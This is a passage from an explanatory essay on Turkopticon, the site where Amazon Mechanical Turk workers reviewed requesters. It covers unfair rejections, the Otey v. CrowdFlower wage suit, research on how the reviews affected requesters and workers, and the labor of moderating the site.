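# What Silberman and Irani Learned from Running Turkopticon, 2008–2015

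## The article and the labor market it describes

Turkopticon began as a website and browser extension on which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT) reviewed the people who hired them. AMT was Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, open from November 2005 to September 30, 2026. M. Six Silberman and Lilly Irani, who were then entering graduate school, built a prototype in October 2008 and launched Turkopticon in January 2009. They ran it for the next decade with help from experienced workers who volunteered as moderators.

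Seven years after Turkopticon's launch, Silberman and Irani (2016) wrote *Operating an Employer Reputation System* about what they had learned. By then Silberman was a project secretary at IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, and Irani was an assistant professor of communication at the University of California, San Diego. Their article appeared in the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal*, in a special issue on platform work whose contributors had met at the Wharton School in November 2015. In the issue's *Introduction*, De Stefano assumed that platform work would exist and asked how the people doing it could get decent labor and social protection.

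Silberman and Irani wrote as Turkopticon's operators, and much of their data came from their own server. They believed that most professional AMT workers used Turkopticon and that its reviews affected how requesters behaved. They also wrote that it had "serious problems that threaten its long-term usefulness to workers". Reviewers argued over how to review, some users harassed others, and the operators' attempts to intervene had mostly created new problems. A redesigned review form, meant to reduce the arguments over reviewing, existed only as a draft from fall 2015. They wrote that better ways of moderating an online community were known, but that Turkopticon lacked the capacity to explore them.

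### The labor process

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk for its own use. Vendors kept uploading duplicate entries to its product catalog, and its engineers could not write software that reliably caught them, so they made a site where employees could flag duplicates in spare moments. Later Amazon opened the site to outsiders and added a way to pay them. Anyone posting work was called a "requester", and a single task was called a "Human Intelligence Task", or HIT. Workers often called themselves Turkers.

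Turkers did tasks that software could not, such as transcribing audio, copying data from web pages and answering academics' surveys. They also categorized data to train machine learning systems, as Irani describes in *Turkopticon* (2025). Most HITs paid less than 50 cents. Silberman and Irani reproduce a listing for 136,725 tasks that involved finding images of real estate agents and paid four cents each.

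A requester wrote the task, set its price and could restrict it to workers with certain qualifications. Small requesters used a web form, while experienced ones posted through AMT's programming interface so that their software could order human work when needed. Amazon charged the requester an additional fee, which was between 20% and 45% of the payment at the time of the article.

Workers browsed a list of available tasks and could preview one before accepting it, which started a clock. A worker who found the task broken or slower than it looked could return it. Otherwise, the worker submitted the result, and the requester could either approve it and pay, or reject it, pay nothing, and still keep and use the work. If the requester did neither, AMT approved the task automatically after a period the requester chose, which was 30 days by default and could not be longer. Some prolific requesters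 set it to a week, or to a day or two. Amazon kept the 30-day limit even for the last tasks on the site, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

Often no person looked at the result. In Silberman and Irani's example, a requester's program posts each photo in a tagging job to two workers. If their answers match, the program pays both. If they differ, it posts the photo a third time, perhaps at a higher price and to a worker with a better qualification, and pays only the two who agree. Because the program checks for agreement rather than accuracy, a careful worker who answers correctly loses the fee when the other two make the same mistake.

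These programs also had bugs that could reject good work on a large scale. Workers who wrote to ask what had happened often got a canned reply or none. One requester told Silberman and Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid, so the whole process had to run "on autopilot". That reasoning is hard to argue with for a single four-cent task, but it is a poor answer to someone who has lost a day's pay.

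### Rejection and the approval rating

Requesters needed some protection, because workers could otherwise submit gibberish all day and be paid for it. Silberman and Irani grant that the power to reject work prevented this fairly well. Workers objected that little stopped requesters from using that power for other purposes. The complaint is as old as Turkopticon. *What's Fair* recounts that in October 2008, Irani posted a HIT asking for a haiku on any topic. Of the 49 people who let her publish their poems, five mentioned Amazon's promise to requesters that they need pay only when "satisfied with the results".

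The participation agreement of December 2014 limited this loosely by requiring requesters to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction". The agreement did not define "reasonable", and Silberman and Irani doubted that anyone could define it in a way that software could apply. Requesters had to give a reason for each rejection, but the form only checked that the box was not empty, so "X" was enough. In the same agreement, Amazon declined to take part in disputes between workers and requesters. It typically answered workers' complaints with a form letter pointing this out.

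Amazon later tightened the wording without changing the arrangement. Under the Amazon Mechanical Turk *Participation Agreement* in force in mid-2026, requesters promised not to reject work "without good cause", which the clause did not define, and Amazon still disclaimed responsibility for disputes. The requester owned the work as soon as the worker had performed the task, even if the requester had not yet paid.

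When a requester rejected a task, the worker lost the fee and their approval rating fell. This rating was the share of their submitted tasks that requesters had approved. Amazon Mechanical Turk's documentation page *GetRequesterWorkerStatistic* defines a worker's approval rate with a single requester as tasks approved divided by tasks approved or rejected. Requesters used the overall rating to decide which workers could see their tasks. Behavioral researchers often required a 95% rating and at least 100 earlier tasks, according to CloudResearch, a company that helps academics run studies online.

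Rejections were most dangerous for workers with few approved tasks. Suppose a requester rejects 100 tasks from each of two workers who have never had a rejection before. The approval rating of a worker with 100,000 approved tasks falls only to 99.9% (100,000 out of 100,100), while that of a worker with 900 falls to 90% (900 out of 1,000). The less experienced worker is now shut out of every task with a 95% threshold and needs 1,000 more approvals without a rejection to reach it again (1,900 out of 2,000), all from requesters who accept lower ratings. A careless requester could do this in an afternoon by rejecting a whole batch, a practice that Turkopticon later petitioned Amazon about in *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*.

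Workers were very concerned about this risk. For *Taking A HIT* (2016), researchers asked Turkers to comment on parts of the participation agreement that mattered to them, and 437 of the 1,092 comments dealt with rejected work. Because the researchers prompted these comments by showing workers the agreement, the count better reflects what worried them than how often work was rejected.

### Wage theft and employee status

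Silberman and Irani's strongest legal claim is that the rejection feature "effectively legalized wage theft in crowd work". They argue that nobody could tell theft from ordinary use of a button Amazon had provided on purpose.

As a statement of law, this claim goes too far, because a requester who rejected good work to get it free was breaking the promise to pay on reasonable satisfaction. But the worker had no practical way to enforce that promise. Amazon would not hear the dispute, the stated reason for a rejection could be a single letter, and four cents was too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The claim therefore depends on the word "effectively", and it seems right as a description of how the market worked. De Stefano is more careful, writing that rejection opened the way to opportunism that could "in some cases" amount to outright wage theft.

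It was also unclear whether Turkers' pay legally counted as wages. The US federal minimum wage covers employees but not independent contractors, and Amazon made every worker agree to be a contractor. That agreement does not settle a worker's legal status. In a July 2015 order in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Jon Tigar cited the Supreme Court's rule that an employee's right to fair pay "cannot be abridged by contract or otherwise waived". If Turkers were legally employees, then, they were owed the minimum wage even though they had agreed to be contractors and even when requesters rejected their work. If they were contractors, they had only the weak remedies in their contract.

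Christopher Otey, a worker in Oregon, sued CrowdFlower in 2012 in a case that might have decided whether such workers were employees. Essif's *The Sub-Subminimum Wage* describes it as the first minimum-wage suit against a crowdsourcing company. CrowdFlower, a San Francisco firm whose co-founder Lukas Biewald had helped gather Turkopticon's first reviews, split large jobs from clients into small tasks and passed them to workers on AMT and elsewhere. Otey and his co-plaintiff argued that CrowdFlower controlled the work so closely through its platform that the workers were employees, regardless of the terms they had clicked to accept. They also alleged that Biewald had said publicly that many of the workers made $2 to $3 an hour.

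The case ended in a settlement. Tigar rejected two versions before approving a third, for $585,507, on July 2, 2015. About $298,000 was for workers, or roughly $15 for each of the 19,992 people CrowdFlower estimated were eligible. An earlier motion had promised crowdworkers "immediate protection", but the plaintiffs removed the phrase and called it a clerical error. Penton (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Workers' Deal Edits OK'd In Min. Wage Suit*, reported that the judge approved further changes in January 2016 that left the sum unchanged. Tigar found a genuine dispute over CrowdFlower's liability, as the law requires for approving such a settlement, but he never ruled on whether the workers were employees.

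A suit against Amazon would have been harder still. Irani points out that Uber drivers can bring a claim against one company, while a Turker works for many requesters through a platform that says it employs nobody. Workers could argue that Amazon and the requester were joint employers, but she warns that such fights can take years or even decades.

### The size of the market and how workers saw it

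Nobody outside Amazon knew how many people worked on Mechanical Turk. In 2011 Amazon reported more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. Silberman and Irani cited much smaller estimates: between 1,000 and 10,000 full-time equivalents in 2013, about 50,000 active workers in 2015, and about 7,300 workers whom a given research lab could reach, also in 2015. About three-quarters of the active workers appeared to be in the United States in 2015.

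Silberman and Irani cite a 2015 study by Sara Kingsley, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who found that 10% of requesters posted 98% of the tasks. A worker could therefore come to depend on a few requesters. Silberman and Irani write that workers often loved big requesters at first for their steady supply of work, but these requesters then grew, streamlined and cut costs. Many workers stayed anyway, because finding another reliable requester took unpaid time.

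The best evidence that most workers did not feel mistreated by requesters comes from Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*. They surveyed 2,026 US workers in December 2019 and 2,068 in March 2020, chosen at random from a near-complete list of active workers. On average, respondents said that 84.5% of requesters treated them honestly and fairly, compared with 74.2% of employers outside AMT. The median worker reported that requesters rejected 1% of their tasks. The mean was 5.7%, so a minority must have had far higher rejection rates than the rest. On average, respondents considered 36% of their rejections unfair. Pay was the main complaint, with 65% feeling underpaid, compared with 43% of Americans in a Gallup poll.

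The authors disclose that they all worked for CloudResearch. The company's business is online research, including studies on AMT, and it promotes its own vetted group of AMT workers to researchers, so it had an interest in the results. The authors' sampling is still better than that of most earlier surveys, which were open to anyone on the site and tended to fill up with the busiest workers.

A bigger problem is that Moss and colleagues gave each person equal weight, and 35% of the people had completed fewer than 100 tasks. The approval percentage only becomes active at 100 tasks, according to *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), so about a third of the sample had no active rating to lose. Workers with more than 5,000 tasks rated somewhat fewer requesters as fair, at 80.7%. That is still above the 75.8% they gave outside employers, so the objection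 weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it. The surveys also came years after the period Silberman and Irani describe, although Moss and colleagues cite a 2011 study by John Horton with a similar result.

Surveys that reached heavier users give a darker picture. Janine Berg of the International Labour Office surveyed more than 1,100 workers on AMT and CrowdFlower in late 2015. De Stefano reports that almost 40% of them called such work their main source of income, and that abusive rejection was among their complaints. In the CloudResearch survey, only 7.5% described AMT as full-time work, and more than half called it paid leisure. Both findings can be true because the surveys reached different groups of workers. A bad requester does more harm to someone who needs the money for rent than to someone filling an idle evening, and Silberman and Irani were mostly writing about workers who needed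 the money.

An average was little help to that worker, because even on CloudResearch's figures about one requester in six was unfair, and in Turkopticon's early years AMT's task list did not show which ones. Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist who studied AMT, called it a "market for lemons" in 2010. Requesters could not tell good workers from bad, so they paid everyone as if they were bad, and the good ones left. He saw the same problem on the other side of the market, where scam requesters taught good workers to avoid all new requesters, so the honest ones got poor work and left too. Ipeirotis later thought that Amazon had improved matters, but Silberman and Irani found in 2016 that workers still struggled to identify good requesters.

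## How Turkopticon collected reviews and what effect they had

Turkopticon began as coursework in fall 2008, when Irani and Silberman were taking Beatriz da Costa's class in arts and computing at the University of California, Irvine. Irani posted a HIT asking workers what they would put in a "Bill of Rights" for Turkers. Silberman (2015), in *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work*, sorted the answers of the 67 people who agreed to make them public. Thirty-five said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Fourteen asked for fair pay in general terms, seven asked for a minimum wage or a minimum price per task, and eight complained that requesters and Amazon did not respond to their concerns. A few wanted nothing changed. One of them wrote that they simply did no work for requesters they disliked, but workers can do this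 only if they already know which requesters to avoid.

Irani and Silberman turned these complaints into four things a worker could rate: pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication. They had planned only to draw an interface, but da Costa urged them to make it work, and they built the site and the browser extension in 48 hours. They hoped that Amazon's managers would see how little effort it took and add a reputation system for requesters to AMT. Turkopticon, which would let workers watch requesters, is named after the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

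On the evening of January 5, 2009, Silberman and Irani deleted their test data and emailed the workers who had shown interest. The site had almost no reviews, so workers had little reason to visit it. Within two days, Irani was talking to Lukas Biewald of CrowdFlower, then called Dolores Labs. Biewald was looking for people to try a new tool for posting tasks on AMT and offered to pay for their test tasks. He told Irani that he wanted AMT to be a more open and honest market. Silberman suggests that he may also have expected workers to rate his own company well.

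Irani used the offer to fill the database. She listed 53 prolific requesters and asked workers how many tasks they had done for each one and how fair, generous, fast and communicative that requester had been. The task brought in 223 responses. Silberman loaded them on January 22, raising the total from two reports to 225.

The survey also changed Turkopticon's design. Irani and Silberman had imagined that requesters were either good or bad, and that workers would file a report each time a bad one mistreated them. The survey instead collected one overall judgment per requester. Irani saw that this would suit the busiest workers, who could not be expected to write up every incident, so the pair rebuilt the database to allow each reviewer one report per requester. The drawback was that a reviewer now had to give a single set of scores to a requester who might post a generous survey task and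 a miserable transcription job in the same week.

Biewald's company put a link to Turkopticon at the bottom of its many HITs for at least a few months. Turkopticon had 122 registered users by June 1, and 58 of them had posted a total of 769 reports. Silberman and Irani write that Biewald's company, CrowdFlower, ended up with more low ratings than any other requester, even though it had stopped posting to AMT in late 2013. Workers knew it for uniformly low pay. It was also one of the most prolific requesters AMT ever had, so the number of low ratings doesn't prove that it was the worst.

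### From a worker's review to the task list

Workers reviewed a requester by giving it up to four scores from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), and they could add a comment. For pay, for instance, they rated how well the requester had paid for the time its HITs took. Under the rules in Turkopticon's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers left a score blank if it did not apply, and they could not delete a review after posting it.

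The extension then averaged each of the four scores across all reviews of that requester. It added a small arrow beside the requester's name on AMT's task list, and workers who moved the mouse over it saw the four averages and the number of reviews. Averages above 3 appeared in green, those between 2 and 3 in yellow and those below 2 in red. Workers who wanted more detail could click through to the comments. Many reviewers who left unfavorable reviews wrote that they should have read the earlier ones first.

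Workers often wrote a review straight after finishing a task, when they knew how long it had taken but not whether the requester would pay. They edited the review after the requester approved or rejected their work, which could take 30 days. Until then, the requester's fairness average could include scores from workers who did not yet know how they would be treated. Some workers posted a warning without scores to tell others that a task was broken.

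By January 2016 the site had 56,000 accounts and 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters, and about 35,000 people used the extension. Far fewer people wrote reviews than read them. Between December 16, 2015 and January 17, 2016, 1,205 reviewers posted 5,205 reviews. In a typical month most reviewers posted only one, while a dozen or so posted more than 50. The average requester had about seven reviews, and since prolific requesters had many more, a large number must have had only two or three.

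By January 2015 only about 13,900 people had ever posted a review, so a claim that 20,000 workers a month wrote reviews during this period cannot be right. A count of 20,000 monthly readers would be plausible, since Irani and Silberman were already reporting 100,000 page views a month in 2013.

### What a 5 meant

Irani and Silberman never defined the scores. The first instruction on the form was to give the ratings that best described one's experience, with no guidance on what hourly pay deserved a 5. In the early years this helped, because workers had to compare notes and so developed a shared sense of how requesters behaved and what workers ought to put up with. But nobody wrote down the veterans' standard, so newcomers could break it without knowing it existed.

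In December 2013 a worker complained on Reddit about "incompetent users" who were ruining the ratings. The worker wrote that some of them thought $1 for an hour's work deserved 5 out of 5, and that others scored every category based on one thing that had pleased or annoyed them. Workers could no longer trust the averages at a glance and had to search the comments for a reviewer with similar standards, which took up the time Turkopticon was supposed to save.

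Figures from the month before give this complaint some support. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) analyzed 105,909 reviews that were on the site in November 2013. Each of the four scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the average of the other three. Some reviewers may have let a single grievance affect every score, although requesters who pay badly may also communicate badly. The scores had a mean of 3.80 and a standard deviation of 1.72. If every score had been either a 1 or a 5, the same mean would give a standard deviation of 1.83, so most reviewers must have used the five-point scale as little more than a thumbs up or thumbs down.

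In spring 2014 workers on Turkopticon's mailing list proposed that reviews give facts instead of opinions. Reviewers would state how long the requester took to pay, whether it approved the work, how long the task took, and what it paid. Some veterans feared that a longer form would become "bubble hell" and put people off reviewing. The discussion lapsed when another crisis arose. Silberman wrote in early 2015 that the form had not changed since 2009, and that Turkopticon had plenty of good ideas but lacked programmers' time.

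Software could have collected much of this information without a form, but Irani and Silberman had already tried that, and it had gone badly. In 2010 an economist persuaded them that workers wanted to know the expected wage for each task, and wrote code for the extension that copied earnings, rejections and completion times from workers' AMT accounts. They released it without consulting the workers, who were very uncomfortable when they worked out what it did. Everyone involved apologized, and the old version came back.

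The form drafted in fall 2015 therefore relied on workers to enter the facts themselves. They would review a particular HIT rather than a requester, which largely reversed the January 2009 decision. The extension could then show the average hourly wage, the share of reviewers whose work the requester had rejected, how many of them thought the rejection unfair, and the average wait for a decision. It could also show whether reviewers had flagged the task as broken or deceptive.

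Suppose reviewers report that a task pays $0.50 and takes four minutes. A worker can do 15 of them in an hour and earn $7.50. If the requester rejects one in ten, the expected wage falls to $6.75 an hour. Workers can use this figure even if they disagree about whether the pay deserves a 3 or a 5.

The number would still have depended on reviewers' own estimates of their time, and on rejections among people who chose to write a review, who may well be the ones who had just lost money. Reviewing each HIT separately would also have spread the same few thousand reviews a month more thinly. Nobody could test how much these problems mattered, because in 2016 the form was still a draft. Turkopticon later invited workers to try a beta version of a successor, Turkopticon 2, and promised to switch to it if many of them used it.

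### Why a reputation might make requesters pay

Despite their faults, the old ratings had measurable effects. The main evidence comes from Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, researchers at the University of Minnesota's business school. Silberman and Irani cited their results from a 2015 draft.

They start with a simple model of a requester deciding whether to cheat. Let *y* be the value of a finished task and *w* the promised pay. A requester who rejects good work gains *y* once, but workers who know its record will then stay away. A requester who pays makes only *y* − *w*, but can do so again in every later period. Let *p* be the share of workers who read reviews and *v* the chance that any other worker knows the requester's record anyway. The share who know is then *p* + *v* − *pv*. If the requester values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, paying is worthwhile when

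(*p* + *v* − *pv*)(*y* − *w*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *y*.

For example, a task might be worth 30 cents to a requester that has promised 20 cents for it, with δ at 0.9 and *v* at 0.1. If nobody reads reviews, honesty is worth 0.1 × 10 / 0.1, or 10 cents, and cheating is worth 30 cents, so the requester cheats. If 55% of workers read reviews, the share who know the requester's record rises to 0.595 and honesty is worth about 60 cents, so the requester pays.

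The researchers asked 100 AMT workers how they decided whether to work for an unfamiliar requester, and 55 mentioned Turkopticon without prompting.

### Did workers act on the reviews?

To find out whether reviews changed workers' choices, Benson and colleagues created 36 requester accounts on AMT in July 2014. They gave 12 of them good reputations on Turkopticon and 12 bad ones by posting 8 to 12 reviews for each from invented reviewer accounts, using text from real reviews. The other 12 had no reviews. The accounts took turns posting the same task for an hour at a time over three days. Workers earned 20 cents for listing the alcoholic items in a picture of a grocery receipt.

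In the researchers' preferred analysis, which leaves out the last 12 hours, the accounts with good reviews received work 84% faster than those with bad reviews. The claim that a good reputation nearly doubled the rate of attracting workers comes from this result. The advantage over accounts with no reviews was smaller. The researchers put it at about 50% in their introduction, but their main estimates for submitted tasks imply about 35%, and over the full three days the difference was not statistically significant.

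Because the accounts differed only in their reviews and the researchers balanced the schedule across times of day, this is strong evidence that the reviews themselves affected workers' behavior. The size of the effect is less certain. Every reviewer gave the bad accounts a 1 on everything, and only 1.1% of real requesters with a similar number of reviews had ratings that bad. On the other hand, nearly half of workers may not have been using Turkopticon at all, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

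A good reputation did not bring better work. In all three groups, between 61% and 63% of submissions had no errors. One requester had told Silberman and Irani that a bad reputation made it effectively impossible to attract workers who would do quality work. The experiment did not support that claim for a simple 20-cent task, though skilled workers may be choosier about harder tasks.

### Were the reviews accurate?

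The fake reviews could show only that workers believed what they read. To test whether workers were right to trust real reviews, the researchers had one assistant pick tasks from well-rated, badly rated and unrated requesters. A second assistant did the tasks as carefully as possible without seeing the ratings, so any difference in how requesters treated the work could not come from the assistant trying harder for the well-rated ones.

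| | Good ratings | No ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks rejected | 3 of 223 | 7 of 164 | 15 of 211 |
| Average days to a decision | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Average advertised pay per task | $0.28 | $0.16 | $0.28 |
| Effective hourly wage | $2.83 | $1.96 | $1.99 |

The well-rated requesters paid about 40% more per hour than the badly rated ones. Both advertised an average of 28 cents a task, so a worker could not have told them apart by AMT's prices alone. Benson and colleagues attribute about 80% of the wage gap to badly rated requesters' tasks taking longer, and only about 20% to rejection. Workers complained most loudly about rejection, but the assistant lost far more money to tasks whose working time was underestimated. The calculation leaves out the damage that a rejection does to a worker's approval rating.

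So the ratings were informative, even though people quarreled over what they meant. But that doesn't mean Turkopticon raised its users' wages by 40%. The figure comes from one assistant, who was probably slower than an experienced Turker, and the difference between good and bad requesters is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.043). Good tasks also run out, so although one worker can move to the best requesters, if everyone did, most would find the work gone. Even the wage from good requesters was less than half the federal minimum of $7.25.

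This scarcity makes it surprising that workers wrote honest reviews at all, since praising a good requester attracts competition for its tasks. The researchers attributed this honesty to altruism, and the audit at least shows that enough reviewers were honest for the averages to be useful.

### What happened when Turkopticon went down

The researchers also studied seven crashes of Turkopticon's server over about a year. The outages lasted ten and a half hours on average. Using a program that regularly recorded the tasks on AMT, the researchers compared how quickly workers took up different requesters' tasks when the site was running and when it was down.

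Without reviews, little changed for badly rated requesters, presumably because their workers had not been reading reviews anyway. Well-rated requesters that seldom posted work lost workers, while the best-known of the well-rated ones gained them. Workers seem to have chosen requesters whose names they already knew. Turkopticon was therefore most valuable to small, honest requesters, the group that Ipeirotis had described scammers driving out of the market. It did less for newcomers with no reviews yet.

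This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because the outages were not assigned at random, although the operators attributed them to technical faults such as software updates rather than to anything happening on AMT. The data also recorded promised pay, not what workers received. Workers did very slightly more work in total during outages, perhaps because they spent less time checking requesters, but these figures don't show whether they regretted it. The outages lasted only a few hours, so they can't show how requesters would behave if Turkopticon disappeared for good.

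So there is no direct test of the model's central prediction, that the threat of bad reviews makes requesters behave better. Some requesters told Silberman and Irani that they kept Turkopticon in mind when reviewing work. But a requester with a ruined reputation could open another account, at least until Amazon began asking requesters for a legal name, address and tax number on July 27, 2014.

### The workers' side of the experiment

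Neither the workers whose choices Benson and colleagues measured in July 2014 nor Turkopticon's operators knew that an experiment was taking place. Silberman recounts that one of the economists had earlier written to the operators about a possible study. The operators made clear that they would not allow experiments on Turkopticon, but offered anonymized review data instead, provided that workers did not object. The correspondence gradually stopped.

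That July, workers saw dozens of new requesters posting identical tasks, with reviews that looked fake. Some thought someone was attacking Turkopticon. Others stopped working because they no longer knew which ratings to trust. Turkopticon's *For those studying Turkers (Journalists, researchers, etc.)* puts the time workers spent investigating at no less than 50 hours over two days. On the third afternoon of the experiment, one worker posted on Reddit a list of the 24 accounts with invented reputations. About an hour later, the researchers contacted the workers, explained what they were doing and promised to pay everyone.

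The researchers' own assistant earned $2.83 an hour from good requesters, and at that rate 50 hours comes to about $140. There were fewer than 300 fake reviews, on a site that held some 200,000 by the following January. The damage to trust was more serious, because workers could not know how small the problem was. Benson and colleagues write that deliberately shutting Turkopticon down for research would be unethical. According to Silberman, the fake reviews affected some workers much as an outage of the whole system would have.

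Real reviews could not have answered the researchers' question about workers' choices as clearly as invented ones. A requester with good reviews usually is a better employer, so workers might be responding to its behavior rather than its ratings. Inventing the reputations let the researchers isolate the effect of ratings. But that would justify the method only if someone who could speak for the workers had agreed to it, and the operators had already said no. The audit and the study of outages required no fake reviews.

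Some workers replied that the main finding was obvious and that the experiment was invalid because they had discovered it while it was still running. To account for the discovery, the researchers checked that their results held without the final hours. Two Turkopticon moderators filed formal complaints with the researchers' institutional review board, the university committee that vets research on people. The board had approved the experiment and, as far as Silberman knew, took no formal action. The researchers apologized to the workers for the frustration they had caused.

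## The work of maintaining and moderating the site

In July 2014, when workers suspected that someone was attacking Turkopticon, two researchers with other jobs were responsible for the site, helped by unpaid volunteers. Silberman describes himself as the "de facto" lead programmer and database administrator. He and Irani answered users' questions and worked with the moderators. In an interview from around September 2013, which IG Metall published, one of them admitted to doing little work on AMT and thought that doing more might make Turkopticon better.

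Silberman and Irani had built Turkopticon in a weekend, and the shortcuts they took caused problems as the site grew. Silberman recalls that their programming framework, Ruby on Rails, made database queries so easy to write that inexperienced programmers like them wrote too many. The extra queries hardly mattered with a hundred users, but with thousands they slowed the pages. Irani and Silberman write in *Stories We Tell About Labor* (2016) that for years the site ran on a shared server they paid for themselves. The hosting company slowed the site further by limiting its processing time, according to *From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure* (Irani and Silberman 2014).

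Users made up for some of the site's shortcomings. One adapted the Firefox extension for Chrome in 2010, two years before the operators released their own Chrome version. A worker known as Miku ran a copy of the whole site for workers to use when the original was too slow. Many workers knew about the copy before Irani and Silberman discovered it in 2013.

Much of the operators' own work was small repairs. Some requesters changed their names and wanted their Turkopticon pages to match. Some workers reviewed the wrong requester because two had the same name, so in 2014 the operators added a warning to the search results. When a mail server refused Turkopticon's confirmation message, the operators confirmed the new user's address by hand. Silberman thought better software could have ended some of these chores, but he considered the mix of code and manual work acceptable given the time and money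 they had. For years the operators answered questions by email, and around 2013 they set up a mailing list where workers and moderators could answer too.

Amazon benefited from this labor. Silberman's dissertation opens with an email from February 2015 in which an AMT support employee suggests that a worker sign up for Turkopticon, but notes that Amazon had no connection with it. One employee's email does not establish company policy, but the operator had already complained in the IG Metall interview that Amazon executives said the community handled the problems bad requesters caused. Irani later wrote that she and Silberman had hoped Amazon would build its own system, but it had instead passed the work of repair and "worker care" to volunteers without asking them. She called burnout among the maintainers "endemic", and it was one reason for the change of leadership in 2019.

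A startup once offered to buy Turkopticon. Irani and Silberman refused because they did not think it was theirs to sell, since workers had produced much of its value by writing the reviews.

### Depending on Amazon's page and on browsers

The extension placed its arrows by finding requesters' names in the code of AMT's task list, which Amazon had never agreed to keep the same. In 2014 Amazon added one formatting element around requesters' names, and Turkopticon vanished from the task list for every user. Silberman reports that some workers stopped working because they no longer knew whom to trust and felt they were "flying blind". Worried users posted on the forums and wrote to the mailing list and the operators' own email. The operators found the cause and released a fix within a day.

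Nothing in Silberman's account suggests that Amazon meant to break the extension. Still, a routine edit by someone who may not have been thinking about Turkopticon could stop people from earning money. The operators could only adapt and expect the extension to break again.

Changes to web browsers caused a more gradual problem, for which the operators were partly responsible. AMT sent its pages over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Turkopticon had also used HTTPS in 2013, but the operators did not set it up again after moving to a shared server at the University of California, San Diego. The extension was therefore adding unencrypted data to an encrypted page. An attacker can tamper with such data on its way to the user, and over 2013 and 2014 Firefox and Chrome began to block it by default.

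By late 2014 Firefox users had to install a second extension or change a setting deep in the browser. Chrome warned its users that Turkopticon was unsafe, and they had to click "Load unsafe script" repeatedly. To help a worker, the operators needed to know the worker's browser and version of Turkopticon, what other scripts were running and sometimes in what order. They exchanged screenshots and error messages with workers by email and on forums. The trouble ended when the university's staff set up HTTPS on a new dedicated server and the operators could tell everyone to replace the old extension with a new one.

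Workers also depended on the operators' judgment, because an extension that can change a web page can also read it. The operators used this access in 2010, when they released and then withdrew code that copied workers' pay records. The economist who wrote the code had prepared a server to combine data from many workers and publish the results. Silberman says it was a mistake to add the code without asking workers first.

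Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist who posted many tasks on AMT, later offered a separate extension called Crowd-Workers, whose stated purpose was to gather similar data. Silberman hoped workers would use it, partly because that would have reduced his own workload, but as of 2015 few seemed to have done so.

### How moderators hid reviews

Moderation began in January 2009, within weeks of the launch, when Silberman and Irani hurriedly added a way to flag and hide reviews that requesters seemed to have written about themselves. Irani and Silberman recall in their 2014 article that occasional abusive rants did little harm while the site was small, but that the aggression began to drive some workers away as reviews accumulated. They added an automatic profanity filter and invited some of the most prolific reviewers to become moderators.

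The filter was simple and caught only some of the abuse, so most moderation decisions began when a user flagged a review. Anyone with an account could do this. A moderator then read the review and, if it broke the site's rules or looked false, added a second flag that hid it from the site but left it in the database. In late 2014 the operators discovered that hidden reviews were still appearing in search results, and they had to fix that.

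Moderators sometimes asked reviewers to correct their reviews. Silberman and Irani give the example of workers who were angry about a rejection and falsely marked the requester's tasks as violating Amazon's terms. Moderators usually asked them to change this because it could scare other workers away from acceptable tasks.

Before appointing the first moderators, the operators posted the candidates' names on a worker forum and waited a week for objections, but received none. They decided against letting all users vote on which reviews to hide because requesters could have opened accounts to vote down criticism, or paid workers to do so. A small group of known workers was harder to manipulate, but people whose reviews were hidden could resent it. One frustrated newcomer called the arrangement a "caste system". Silberman preferred "hierarchy of powers" and thought the hierarchy unfortunate but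 necessary. He and Irani tried to answer such complaints at length.

Users could also comment beneath a review, but they could not flag comments. After a few people used comments to post racist and sexist remarks and insult other users, the operators switched off commenting for everyone. They restored it only to users whose applications they approved, and they went through applications at least three times a week. This kept out casual trolls, but requesters now needed permission to answer a review publicly, and operators still had to deal by hand with anything harmful that approved users posted.

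### Checking that reviewers were workers

Anyone with a working email address could open a Turkopticon account. The operators could not see Amazon's records of who had worked for whom, so they could not confirm that a reviewer had worked for a particular requester, or had ever worked on AMT.

Some requesters took advantage of this to review themselves. Moderators looked for clues in the reviewer's email address and earlier reviews, and sometimes wrote to the reviewer directly. These checks could expose a careless requester but could miss one who had patiently built up a convincing account. The economists exploited the same gap in 2014 with their invented reviewers. Honest workers suffered too, because some workers were quick to accuse others of "shilling" for a requester when their experiences differed.

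The operators could have asked for each reviewer's AMT worker number, but many workers had good reason to keep it secret. A requester might punish a critic by rejecting their work, so Turkopticon showed only part of each reviewer's email address unless the reviewer chose a screen name. Workers also feared Amazon. In *We Are Dynamo*, Salehi, Irani and colleagues quote one who worried that Amazon could subpoena a list of worker numbers and learn whom to suspend.

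Dynamo was a website where workers organized campaigns. In 2014, its developers found a way to use AMT to check that people were workers without learning who they were. They posted a HIT on AMT that was open only to workers with more than 100 approved tasks. Each worker who accepted it received a single-use registration code for opening a Dynamo account under a randomly generated name, such as "excited_iguana". Dynamo kept no record connecting the account to a worker number.

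Turkopticon's users were interested in adopting this method. It would have made it much harder to create fake accounts in bulk, but it would not have shown whether a reviewer had worked for the requester they reviewed. A requester could also still have paid a real worker for praise. A threshold of 100 approved tasks would have excluded newcomers, who had the most to lose from a batch of rejections.

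The operators had not yet added the technique when Ali Alkhatib, one of Dynamo's developers, told them in November 2015 that Amazon had disabled it. Silberman and Irani do not explain how or why. The technique required a HIT on Amazon's own site, so it could work only as long as Amazon allowed it.

### Two decisions about personal information

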